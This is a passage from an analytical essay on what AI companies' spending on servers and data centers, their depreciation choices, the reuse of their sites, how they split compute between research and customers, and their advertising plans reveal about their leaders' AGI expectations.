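A company also chooses how much to spend on assets that wear out quickly. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet telling investors in October that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent to data centers. If nearly all of its $51.4 billion of capex was technical infrastructure, that is about $33 billion of servers and $18 billion of data centers. Spread over six years, the servers would add about $5.6 billion a year to depreciation, while the data centers would add only $0.9 billion if they last 20 years on average. So most of what Alphabet has to earn back soon is the cost of servers.

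Someone who expects AGI soon would probably favor servers, because they want working chips by 2028 and have less use for a building that opens in 2031. Someone who expects steady scaling can buy land, power connections and buildings early and buy the chips later, because chips get cheaper every year and buildings hold their value better.

This incentive is strong because idle chips cost far more to hold than an empty building. The Texas campus will cost $14 billion without servers, and Epoch AI puts a complete one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so the servers and other computing equipment would cost roughly $24 billion. Holding the building empty for a year would cost about $1.4 billion at a financing rate of 10 percent, before wear and upkeep. Holding the chips for a year would cost about $11 billion at the 46 percent rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100. A company that expects to need the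 site a year later should have the building ready and buy the chips at the last moment.

A company might favor servers over buildings because it expects AGI soon or because it fears a slump in demand. If a slump is likely, servers are the safer choice because they have about six years to pay for themselves, while a building commits the company for decades. An executive who expects AGI soon might instead want more buildings than usual. If AI helps engineers design much better chips, today's servers could quickly lose their value, but the new chips would still need a building with electricity.

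Alphabet's mix is also about what any company building complete sites would have. In the Texas and Epoch AI figures, the building, power and cooling account for 37 percent of the total, close to Alphabet's 35 percent. ARPU's *The Moving Finish Line of AI CapEx*, a newsletter article on the second-quarter results, gives a higher construction cost of $15 million to $20 million per megawatt. With $24 billion of equipment per gigawatt, the building's share would then be 38 to 45 percent. The comparison is rough because Alphabet designs its own chips, which may cost it less than Nvidia's. But a company could arrive at the 65–35 split without any unusual belief about when AGI will arrive.

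Construction schedules also affect the mix of long-lived and short-lived assets. A company that has just started several sites will seem to favor long-lived assets, then servers a year or two later, because the buildings come first and the servers arrive near the end. Shortages of power and space can also delay the servers. ARPU quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2025 that the company could get enough chips but lacked "warm shells to plug into". Any extra spending on buildings after that would have reflected the shortage, whatever Microsoft thought about AGI.

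Joint ventures further distort the comparison between companies. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $106.0 billion of servers and network equipment on its books and $58.8 billion of buildings. The Louisiana and Texas campuses will cost $41 billion together, but Meta's accounts show only its stakes in them, recorded as investments. If Meta had built them itself, its buildings would eventually have come to about $100 billion. Its property list alone therefore makes it appear to favor short-lived assets much more than it does.

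A better signal would be a company that kept buying servers while turning down cheap opportunities to secure land and power for the 2030s. That would suggest its leaders either expected the important years to come soon or feared that demand wouldn't last. Alphabet has done the opposite, signing energy contracts that run as late as 2054.

### Why accounting lives are weak evidence

The working life a company assigns to its servers seems to directly reflect its expectations, since it is an official estimate of how long they will be useful. The estimate also has a large effect on reported profit. If a company buys $60 billion of servers, it records $10 billion of depreciation a year if it expects them to last six years, or $15 billion if it expects them to last four. Choosing four years doesn't change the cash spent, but it lowers reported profit by $5 billion in each of the first four years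 and raises it by $10 billion in each of the next two.

Most of the big companies assume useful lives of five to six years, according to ARPU. Meta's accounts suggest a similar figure. It recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment in the first quarter of 2026, or $17.5 billion at an annual rate, on equipment that had cost an average of $102 billion. Dividing the cost by the annual charge gives 5.8 years. This probably overstates the life Meta assumes, because some equipment may still be in use after Meta has written off its full cost. With a four-year life, depreciation would have been about $2.0 billion higher that quarter, equal to about 11 percent of Meta's operating income in the second quarter. Executives therefore have a reason unrelated to AGI to prefer longer lives.

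Expecting AGI soon could justify either shortening or lengthening the assumed life of a chip. If AI progress speeds up, Nvidia and its rivals may sell much better chips every year, and companies will want to replace old ones sooner. But if AGI makes compute scarce, customers will pay for anything that works, and a company could run a seven-year-old chip at a profit.

Rental prices in 2026 provide some evidence for both effects. ARPU points to strong rents for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, as a sign that old hardware can keep earning after newer generations arrive. In Sarı's survey, though, rents rose for chips released since 2020 but fell for older ones. A company could use these prices to justify quite a long accounting life for its A100s, but would have to be more careful about assuming the same for chips released in 2026.

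Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether chips or electricity is harder to get. Suppose a site has enough power for either 1,000 old chips that earn $1.50 an hour each or 600 new ones that earn $5 each. Switching raises annual revenue from about $13 million to $26 million. If the new chips cost $40,000 each, or $24 million in total, the extra revenue pays for them in less than two years. A company short of power should therefore retire old chips that still work, while one with spare power should keep them and add new ones. A company that can't get new chips will use the old ones until they fail. An executive who expects AGI in 2028 could expect either shortage.

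An outsider who sees a company cut the assumed life of its servers from six years to five should hardly change their estimate of whether its leaders expect AGI soon. Suppose half the leaders with short expectations think faster obsolescence will matter more, and the other half think scarcity will. If leaders who expect steady scaling are split the same way, both groups are equally likely to make the cut, so the likelihood ratio is one. Even if short expectations made the cut 1.5 times as likely, a 20 percent probability that the leaders hold them would rise only to 27 percent.

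When a company actually replaces its chips matters more than the useful life it assumes in its accounts. ARPU gives the example of a $50,000 chip that a company expects to use for five years, at a cost of $10,000 a year. If the company has to replace it after three, the cost rises to $16,667 a year, which adds $667 million a year for every 100,000 chips. Outsiders would learn of the mistake when the company recorded a loss on the old chips or suddenly raised its capex to replace them. That rise in capex could easily be mistaken for growing confidence in AI.

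Accounting choices can also change reported capex directly. In July 2026 an accounting change lowered Microsoft's spending forecast to $175 billion, although its investment plans were largely the same, according to the newsletter ARPU. ARPU doesn't explain the change, but reclassifying leases could have this effect, since Microsoft counts finance leases as capex but not ordinary operating leases. A building could then drop out of the total while Microsoft kept using and paying for it.

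Investors were giving companies a reason to report lower numbers. Alphabet's shares had just fallen 6 percent after it raised its forecast and reported negative free cash flow. Microsoft's rose 15 percent, mostly on strong cloud growth and positive free cash flow. An outsider who took Microsoft's lower forecast as a sign of doubt about AI would have been wrong, and would have been wrong again about the next cut, in October 2026, which was explained by late deliveries.

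## Whether AI data centers can be used for other work

A company that builds a data center for AGI and is wrong about when AGI will arrive loses less money if it can use the site for other work, so even people who doubt that AGI is near have more reason to build.

### From training to ordinary cloud work

Training a large model makes the heaviest demands on a site. Thousands of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results, so the builder pays for very fast links between them. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack of ordinary servers, and needs liquid cooling. The site can be almost anywhere with land and power, because training doesn't have to respond to customers quickly.

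Moving from training to inference wastes part of that network but little else. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, note that AI companies already use the same kinds of chips for both. A compressed model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fits on a single Nvidia H100, which they estimate can produce about 90 tokens, or word fragments, per second. The biggest models need several linked chips, but far fewer than a training run does. Their larger argument is that inference should move to personal computers, and one of them has patents pending on related technology. If that happened, data centers would lose some of their most obvious alternative work.

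Location and software also matter more for inference. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* explains that Anthropic's customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region, so a site in Louisiana can't serve all of them. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it has a wide choice of sites. A lab whose software supports only one kind of chip could take over fewer sites.

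The next fallback use for AI data centers is running the software that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said three giant transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, run recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and advertising. AI chips therefore suit the job, but extra computing power brings only modest gains. In a Meta test, a new ranking model that uses more compute and data raised conversions on Instagram (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by more than 2 percent.

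By a rough calculation, a new one-gigawatt site used only for advertising would have to raise Meta's revenue by about 5.4 percent to pay for itself, even if all the extra revenue were profit. Meta's revenue, nearly all from advertising, is running at $258 billion a year. At the costs used earlier, the site's $24 billion of computing equipment costs $11 billion a year to hold, its $14 billion building adds about $2 billion a year in financing and wear, and running the site costs $0.9 billion a year. If Meta already owned the site and nobody would rent it, a revenue rise of about 0.35 percent would cover the running costs.

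Ordinary cloud work, such as websites, databases and storage, runs mostly on general-purpose processors. An owner who converted an AI site to this work would have to replace the AI chips, which make up most of the site's cost. The building would keep its power connection, but it would have more cooling than it needed and might be far from the cities where cloud customers want their servers. The building would also remain useful for later generations of AI chips.

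### A lower threshold for buying

The c/r rule assumed that idle compute earns nothing. Let s be its salvage value, meaning what a unit earns in its next-best use if the hoped-for demand doesn't come. The unit then earns r with probability p and s otherwise, so it is worth buying when:

p × r + (1 − p) × s > c, or equivalently p > (c − s)/(r − s)

If a unit costs $1 and earns $2 from customers, the threshold is 50 percent when the unit has no other use. If it could earn $0.50 in another use, the threshold falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 33 percent. The two companies in the earlier example, which put the probability of the highest demand at 20 percent and 35 percent, would order as follows.

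| Salvage value per dollar of compute | Threshold | Order, leaning toward steady scaling | Order, leaning toward a short expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| $0.25 | 43% | 300 | 300 |
| $0.50 | 33% | 300 | 1,000 |
| $0.80 | 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An order of 1,000 units from a company with no fallback would imply that its leaders think very high demand is more likely than not. With a salvage value of $0.80, the same order implies only that they give it a one in six chance, and both companies would place it. Reuse always lowers the confidence in AGI that an outsider can infer from a large order, but it doesn't always hide a difference in beliefs. At a salvage value of $0.50, the two companies' orders differ.

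Reuse also reduces the risk of bankruptcy. If a company has no savings, earns $4 per dollar of compute sold, and could face demand as low as 100 units, it can safely order 400 units when unsold units earn nothing. If unsold units earn half their cost from other work, it can safely order 700. With demand at 100, sales to customers would cover the cost of 400 units, and the other 600 units would earn enough to cover the remaining 300.

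### What executives say they would do with a surplus

Zuckerberg made a similar argument to investors in October 2025. He said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta should build early to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business. In the worst case, it would slow construction and "grow into what we build". Briefly's *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors* reports that he was also willing to sell excess compute.

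The plan made sense even if Zuckerberg didn't believe superintelligence was likely to arrive soon. He also said the core business could profitably use much more compute than it was getting. If that holds for everything Meta builds, then s is greater than c, the threshold is zero, and Meta should build regardless of its views on AGI. The claim can't hold without limit, because each additional data center improves the advertisements less. Zuckerberg also had a reason to stress the fallback, since his audience was worried about the cost.

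A company loses less by growing into surplus buildings than into surplus chips. If it has twice the compute it needs and its needs grow 50 percent a year, it will take about 1.7 years to use everything. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, the cost of the same computing power falls by nearly half in that time, so the company will have paid almost twice as much for the surplus chips as it would have by waiting. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told the same investors that Meta was preparing data center sites so that it could add capacity quickly when needed. This avoids most of the loss because the company can buy the chips last.

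On Microsoft's own earnings call that day, Satya Nadella described a "fungible fleet" of data centers that the company can switch between training, inference, recommendation engines, databases and streaming (Microsoft, 2025). He said Microsoft buys new chips every year instead of filling all its sites with one generation, and doesn't build for a single AI company as if it were merely hosting that company. Amy Hood added that Microsoft doesn't bring in processors and storage equipment until contracts start. If a customer withdrew before then, Microsoft would be left with a building but no surplus chips.

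Nadella also said on that call that he didn't expect AGI, as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI defined it, "anytime soon". Microsoft reported $34.9 billion of capex for the quarter, compared with $19.4 billion at Meta, where Zuckerberg was preparing for superintelligence. The companies count leases differently, and Nadella had a commercial reason to call AGI distant, because some of Microsoft's rights under the contract lasted only until AGI or 2030. Still, if a company with many uses for its data centers can spend this much while its chief executive publicly doubts that AGI is near, a large budget is weak evidence that a company expects AGI soon.

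### Who has somewhere to put extra compute

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent spare capacity to their many cloud customers, and Google can also use it for search and advertising. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as quickly (D'Innocenzio). Amazon doesn't depend on one particular lab succeeding, because its Bedrock service sells access to models from several companies. Jassy also predicted that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, Amazon's main service for renting computers (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

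Jassy also argued that AI spending brings ordinary cloud business with it. Fitzgerald quotes him saying that as customers invest in AI, Amazon sees "a corresponding increase in core consumption", and that he expects the link to strengthen as more AI products go into regular use. AI and core spending may instead rise together because growing companies buy more of both. But if Jassy is right, a unit of AI compute earns Amazon more than its own rent. In the example, raising r from $2 to $2.20, with s at $0.50, would lower the threshold from 33 percent to 29 percent. The extra revenue would raise r but not s, because customers who stopped spending on AI in a slump would also stop buying the storage and networking that went with it.

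Meta had no established cloud business through which to sell surplus compute, but it began planning one in 2026. *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg confirmed the plan in July but thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's compute for a short-term profit. He expected higher margins from selling AI services that run on it. Li said Meta still didn't have enough compute for all its profitable uses. Selling some of it could therefore mean that outsiders were offering more than Meta's least valuable internal projects would earn, rather than that Meta had overbuilt.

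Labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI have fewer other uses for surplus compute than cloud companies do. A lab can do more research or let its customers use more, but neither may bring in much money if its models have fallen behind. If a lab could recover only $0.10 per dollar of compute, its threshold in the example would be 47 percent, compared with 33 percent for a cloud company that could recover $0.50. A large order that a lab can't cancel therefore implies more confidence in high demand than the same order from Amazon.

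### A training site that found a tenant

The clearest example of reuse so far is the first Colossus site, which xAI built to train its own models. In May 2026 its owner, SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would get more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, and use them to increase capacity for paying subscribers. A site that xAI had hurried to build for training could therefore switch to serving a competitor's customers within weeks.

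xAI apparently had compute to spare. The Miami Herald (2026) cites an internal memo that put the company's use of its chips at only 11 percent. That could mean that many chips had nothing to do or that xAI's software used them inefficiently, and Musk had been bringing in SpaceX staff to improve it. xAI kept its larger Colossus 2 site for its own models at first, but Willison noted in June that Anthropic had booked space there too, and that Google had also bought capacity from xAI.

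The deal makes the rush to build Colossus look less like a bet that only early AGI could repay. But xAI was lucky in its timing, and found a tenant quickly because its rival Anthropic had badly underestimated its own demand. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, while its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

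### If everyone overbuilds at once

These fallbacks could all fail together. The salvage value in the formula is what compute earns when AI demand disappoints, but the high rents of 2026 come from a shortage. The Colossus deal shows what a site is worth when one lab needs less compute while others need more. If every lab had been using 11 percent of its chips, SpaceX would have struggled to find a tenant willing to pay enough to cover the site's cost.

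Shares of two smaller cloud providers fell on July 1, when Bloomberg reported Meta's plan to sell excess compute. CoreWeave fell 10.8 percent and Nebius fell 12.4 percent, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Investors feared that Meta would both compete with these companies and buy less from them. There are also few large buyers. Anthropic alone has agreements for capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the data center company Fluidstack, so if its sales stalled, several owners could be looking for new tenants at the same time.

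Suppose a surplus unit earns $0.50 if only its owner has overbuilt and $0.10 if the whole industry has. If the two cases are equally likely, the average salvage value is $0.30 and the threshold is 41 percent. If overbuilding is always industry-wide, the threshold is 47 percent, close to the 50 percent threshold with no fallback. In that case, the company that ordered 700 units because it expected to recover half their cost would take in only 460c and owe 700c.

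Using surplus capacity for advertising is a safer fallback for Meta than renting it out, because its value to Meta doesn't depend on how many data centers other companies have built, though a recession could still cut advertising revenue. An executive who plans to rent out any surplus must think an industry-wide slump is fairly unlikely, but they could think so whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2045.

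### Sites built for one training run

Spending on things that have no second use would be better evidence. A company might build a remote site for a single enormous training run, with links between chips that inference doesn't need, little outside network capacity, and chips that run only its own models. Suppose these features add $0.20 to the cost of each unit of compute, bring in another $0.50 if the run succeeds, and are worthless otherwise. They are worth paying for only if the run has at least a 40 percent chance of success, compared with 33 percent for the reusable part of the site, so the extra $0.20 is stronger evidence of the company's confidence in the run than the dollar spent on the rest.

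Microsoft expects its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach two gigawatts, but the site's size is weak evidence that the company is betting on one giant training run. Nadella has written that Microsoft will connect every Fairwater data center to its earlier AI supercomputers, so that developers can spread both training and inference across them.

Even a true single-purpose site wouldn't prove that its builder expects AGI soon. Labs would also train larger models if scaling continued steadily, and a company could build a specialized site because it expected to recover the cost from ordinary sales of its next model. The evidence would be stronger if the company had turned down a flexible design at a similar price, or if the site could plausibly pay off only by automating most cognitive work within a few years. Outsiders would have trouble finding this out. Satellite images show a site's size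 and much of its cooling equipment, but not how the chips inside are connected or what other designs the company considered.

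## How labs divide computing power between research and customers

How a lab divides its chips between customers and research could reveal more about its leaders' beliefs than the size of its site, although satellite images can't show that division. A lab can shift chips between the two much faster than it can change its orders for new ones, so the division more closely reflects what its leaders think now.

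### Four uses for a lab's chips

A final training run produces a model that the lab releases. Research experiments lead up to it and include testing ideas at different scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that never leave the lab. Customer inference runs finished models for users of the lab's products. Internal inference runs them for the lab's own staff, who use them to write code or analyze experiments. If the models become good enough, internal inference could also include running AI that plans and carries out AI research largely by itself.

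Final training runs get most of the publicity but only a small share of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final runs for models it released, such as GPT-4.5. They found shares of 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

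The size of a flagship training run is a poor guide to how much a lab invests in research. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### What each belief predicts

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might develop by 2030, and gives AI that speeds up AI research as an example of how progress could accelerate dramatically. Lab leaders who expect this soon have a reason to shift compute toward experiments and internal inference, even if they have to turn away paying customers, because a lab that reaches this point a few months before its rivals might gain far more than it lost in sales.

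Leaders who expect steady scaling would divide computing power according to customer demand. They would still do a lot of research, because a lab with an outdated model loses its customers. But if demand jumped, they would use more chips to serve customers and delay some experiments.

### Amodei's half-and-half model

In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. The customers' half brings in $150 billion of revenue, which covers the full $100 billion and leaves $50 billion of profit.

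The lab aims for an even split between research and customers but doesn't control the result, because it orders compute before it knows how much customers will want. If customers want less than the lab planned for, the spare chips go to research and the lab may lose money. If they want more, less compute is left for research and the lab makes a larger profit.

| Compute that customers want | Compute left for research | Revenue | Profit |
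|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $65 billion | $35 billion | $195 billion | $95 billion |

A lab that spends 70 percent of its compute on research may simply have had a bad year for sales. The prediction that short AGI expectations lead a lab to favor research applies to labs with plenty of customer demand. If customers want $65 billion of compute but the lab keeps $50 billion for research, it gives up $45 billion of revenue.

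Amodei expected a split somewhere in the middle because he thought research has logarithmic returns, which means each doubling of compute improves a model by about the same amount. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would pay for a model only 1.4 times as large, and the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring good engineers. He concluded that the research share would be neither 10 percent nor 90 percent, and used 50 percent as a round number.

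Logarithmic returns don't lead to that conclusion by themselves. Let D be what the lab's leaders think each doubling of research compute is worth, and R the amount they spend on it. One more dollar of research is then worth D/(R × ln 2), while one more dollar of compute for customers brings in $3. The two are equal when:

R = D/(3 × ln 2) ≈ 0.48 × D

A lab that spends $50 billion on research is acting as if D, the value of a doubling, were about $104 billion. A lab that spends $70 billion is acting as if D were about $146 billion. With $100 billion of compute, the research share stays between 10 and 90 percent only if D is between about $21 billion and $187 billion. That range is wide, but leaders who thought one more doubling might get them to AGI could easily put D above it. Amodei's middle share therefore depends on an assumption about the value of better models, which is roughly what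 he and Patel disagreed about.

### Patel's objection

Patel objected to Amodei treating the 50 percent share of compute for research as a constant. He argued that if AI progress is fast and more compute makes it faster, a lab should put more than half its compute into research and not make a profit. He also said that a company makes a profit when others could do more with the money than it can, which is an odd position for a lab on the verge of AGI.

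Amodei answered that he meant diminishing returns after a lab already spends $50 billion a year on research. Patel replied that even the diminished return on a genius could be quite high. Amodei then said of the industry as a whole that a lab doing only research couldn't pay for the next year's compute, and one doing no research would fall behind and lose its customers.

Those arguments rule out 0 and 100 percent, but Patel was asking why the share shouldn't be 70 or 80. The formula supports him there, since a lab that values progress more should do more research. But Amodei's point about next year's compute is stronger than he made it sound. Suppose a lab has already paid for a dollar of compute. The lab can use it for research now, or serve customers and collect $3 to spend on compute next year. If chips also keep getting 45 percent more performance per dollar each year, that $3 will buy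 more than four times as much computing power as the lab gave up.

A lab that expects AGI in 2029 could therefore sensibly favor customers in 2026 to pay for more research in 2027 and 2028, contrary to the simple prediction that labs with short expectations put research first. Putting research first makes sense for leaders who think the decisive progress is less than about a year away, or that research done now will make later research several times more productive. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of serving customers, because the last customers a lab serves may pay less than average, and this year's research also protects next year's revenue. Patel thought a lab that stopped training new models would keep its profits for only about two months.

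### What the labs have actually done

Outsiders know the split for only a few companies and years, mostly from financial documents that reached the press. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate for OpenAI on figures the company had shown investors that September: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put research spending at $2 billion and total research and development spending at $5 billion.

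For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used reports by The Information that the company had spent $4.1 billion training models and had a gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers, so these figures imply that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference.

| Lab and year | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share |
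|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Roughly the same | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and is consistent with other spending figures. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Research at $9 billion would be 53 percent of that.

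The estimate of $6.8 billion for Anthropic in 2025 is also consistent with later figures. The research firm Sacra puts the company's total compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year. That leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a little more than the roughly $2 billion of the third quarter.

The OpenAI figures for 2024 somewhat overstate research's share of computing spending, because they probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If that inference had cost another $1 billion, the research share would have been 64 percent instead of 74.

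Research took most of the compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2025, but it isn't clear that it still does. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. For research to have taken more than half of that, serving customers must have cost less than 24 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 60 cents in 2025. Amodei's illustrative examples use 33 cents and 25 cents, which would put research at 31 percent and 48 percent of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter.

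The higher price of short-term compute could explain the whole rise to 58 cents in the third quarter, even if Anthropic moved no chips to research. Short-term compute made up $5.0 billion of that quarter's $9.9 billion bill. If it cost one and a half times the normal rate, the premium came to about $1.7 billion. Without that premium, Anthropic would have spent 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the same as before.

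Outsiders know even less about Google and Meta. Epoch AI's first guess is that each company's AI lab uses about half of the company's compute. It estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. If Google had moved the equivalent of 300,000 H100s from its cloud customers to DeepMind, outsiders couldn't have detected it.

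### Research spending at a young company

A high research share is limited evidence that a lab expects AGI soon, because it is also common among companies with other beliefs. Any company developing an expensive product before it has many customers will spend most of its money on research.

In another of Amodei's examples, a lab trains an AI model for $1 billion. The next year the model earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. That same year, the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the lab loses money and 91 percent of its compute bill goes to training. If the next model cost $3 billion, the share would be 75 percent. If it cost $1 billion again, the share would be 50 percent. The research share in this example depends on how fast training budgets grow, and they can grow quickly under steady scaling too.

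Research's share of compute should then fall as sales catch up. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's IPO filing. If serving customers cost 60 cents of that, research took about three-quarters of the compute, much like OpenAI's share in 2024. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its compute expense grew 3.8-fold, from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

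In Amodei's model, a surge in customer demand reduces the share of computing power left for research whatever a lab's leaders believe, so a falling share at Anthropic doesn't show that its leaders had become less confident about AGI. Research can also grow while its share falls. At OpenAI, the share fell from about three-quarters to half between 2024 and 2025, while spending on research rose about 80 percent.

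### Using AI to do AI research

Internal inference is more directly tied to short AGI expectations, because a lab that expects AI to automate research would presumably start using it that way. Anthropic appears to plan on this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI. By his account, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is somewhat better evidence than a remark in an interview, but a company about to sell shares also benefits from describing an exciting future.

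Labs already use their own models heavily. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the financial data company PitchBook, wrote that over 80 percent of Anthropic's production code was merged through Claude, its AI model, in June. Amodei told Patel that the share of code AI writes is a very weak test of its abilities. He thought it mattered more whether models could complete whole engineering tasks, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.

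Writing code with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) also takes little compute. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and each uses $500 of compute a day on agents. That comes to about $0.9 billion a year, or about 2 percent of Anthropic's compute bill, which was running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Any lab would pay that if the agents made its expensive engineers noticeably faster, even if its leaders thought AGI was 30 years away.

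Suppose the lab runs 100,000 research agents around the clock at $10 an hour each. They cost $8.8 billion a year, or 22 percent of the same bill, not counting the experiments they run. If customers would have paid $3 for each dollar of that compute, the lab is giving up $26 billion a year in sales. Its leaders must think the research is worth more than that, and they probably wouldn't unless they expected very fast progress.

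None of the published splits would reveal such a change, because they divide compute into research and customer inference, and work by AI agents could be counted as research along with ordinary experiments. An outsider would see only a fall in revenue per dollar of compute, which could equally come from higher chip prices or weak sales. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus describes the company as focused on improving this ratio. A lab planning to move much of its compute to internal use would have a reason not to make that statement to investors. But cheaper inference could raise the ratio even while research grew, so the statement doesn't rule out such a plan.

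### Changes that would be informative

The strongest sign that a lab's leaders expect AGI soon would be rationing service to paying customers to free chips for research. Perhaps 30 percent of leaders who expect AGI soon would do this, compared with 5 percent of those who expect steady scaling. That likelihood ratio of 6 would raise a 20 percent probability that a lab's leaders expect AGI soon to 60 percent. These numbers are guesses, but the ratio should be high because a lab that expects steady growth has little reason to give up profitable sales that help pay for its next data centers.

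Rationing alone is much weaker evidence. Anthropic introduced usage limits that frustrated many customers, according to the consulting firm Forrester, but it was also short of compute. A lab short of compute would have to limit usage whether its leaders expected AGI soon or not. If 60 percent of leaders with short expectations and 50 percent of the others would impose limits, then seeing limits raises a 20 percent probability that a lab's leaders have short expectations to only 23 percent.

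How a lab allocates new capacity is also informative, because it has to choose who gets the chips first. Anthropic's plan to use the Colossus site for paying subscribers is slight evidence against the idea that its leaders wanted every spare chip for research. The evidence is weak because chips are partly interchangeable. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its cloud providers, so it could have served subscribers from Colossus and used the chips this freed elsewhere for experiments.

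Anthropic also bought short-term compute at a premium instead of taking more chips from its researchers. So its leaders apparently thought the research they would otherwise have canceled was worth at least that price. A lab that only feared falling behind OpenAI might have made the same decision.

xAI moved compute the other way, renting Colossus to a competitor. Someone who expected AI to start automating research within a year would normally want to keep the site. But xAI was reportedly making little use of its chips, so it may have given up very little research by renting the site out. The deal would be better evidence of a long expectation if xAI's researchers had been competing for those chips when it let them go.

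## Advertising, shopping and consumer products at AI labs

AI labs are short of chips and experienced researchers, and they depend on their users' trust. An advertising business uses up some of all three, so a lab that starts one may not expect AGI soon.

### Why sell ads if AGI is near?

In January 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, repeated a joke from social media that companies planning to rely on advertising must be nowhere close to AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called such plans "tells". If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others believed AGI was around the corner, he asked, "why would you bother with ads then?"

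If AGI would earn its owner roughly $1 trillion a year, each day of delay would cost about $2.7 billion. OpenAI forecast $13.4 billion of advertising revenue for 2026 and 2027 combined, so on that assumption, building the ad business would be a mistake if it delayed AGI by five days or more.

Hassabis also worried that ads could make people doubt an assistant's recommendations, and he thought they would share their lives with it only if they believed it worked for them. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that users can't check whether a company has tuned its answers to favor a sponsor. The risk to trust is a good reason to avoid ads, but it isn't clearly a stronger reason for a lab that expects AGI soon. Because trust usually erodes over years, a lab that expects to be selling subscriptions in 2040 has more to lose than one that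 expects AGI in 2028.

Hassabis runs a competing lab, and Google can afford to keep ads out of its Gemini assistant because it sells so many in Google Search. In another interview that month, quoted in 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads*, he gave a simpler explanation: "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue."

### Ads in ChatGPT

Altman once called ads a last resort, and in 2024 he described combining them with AI as "uniquely unsettling". On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go tier. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes a mock-up of a hot sauce ad below Mexican recipes. The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. It justified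 the ads as a way to give more people access with fewer usage limits.

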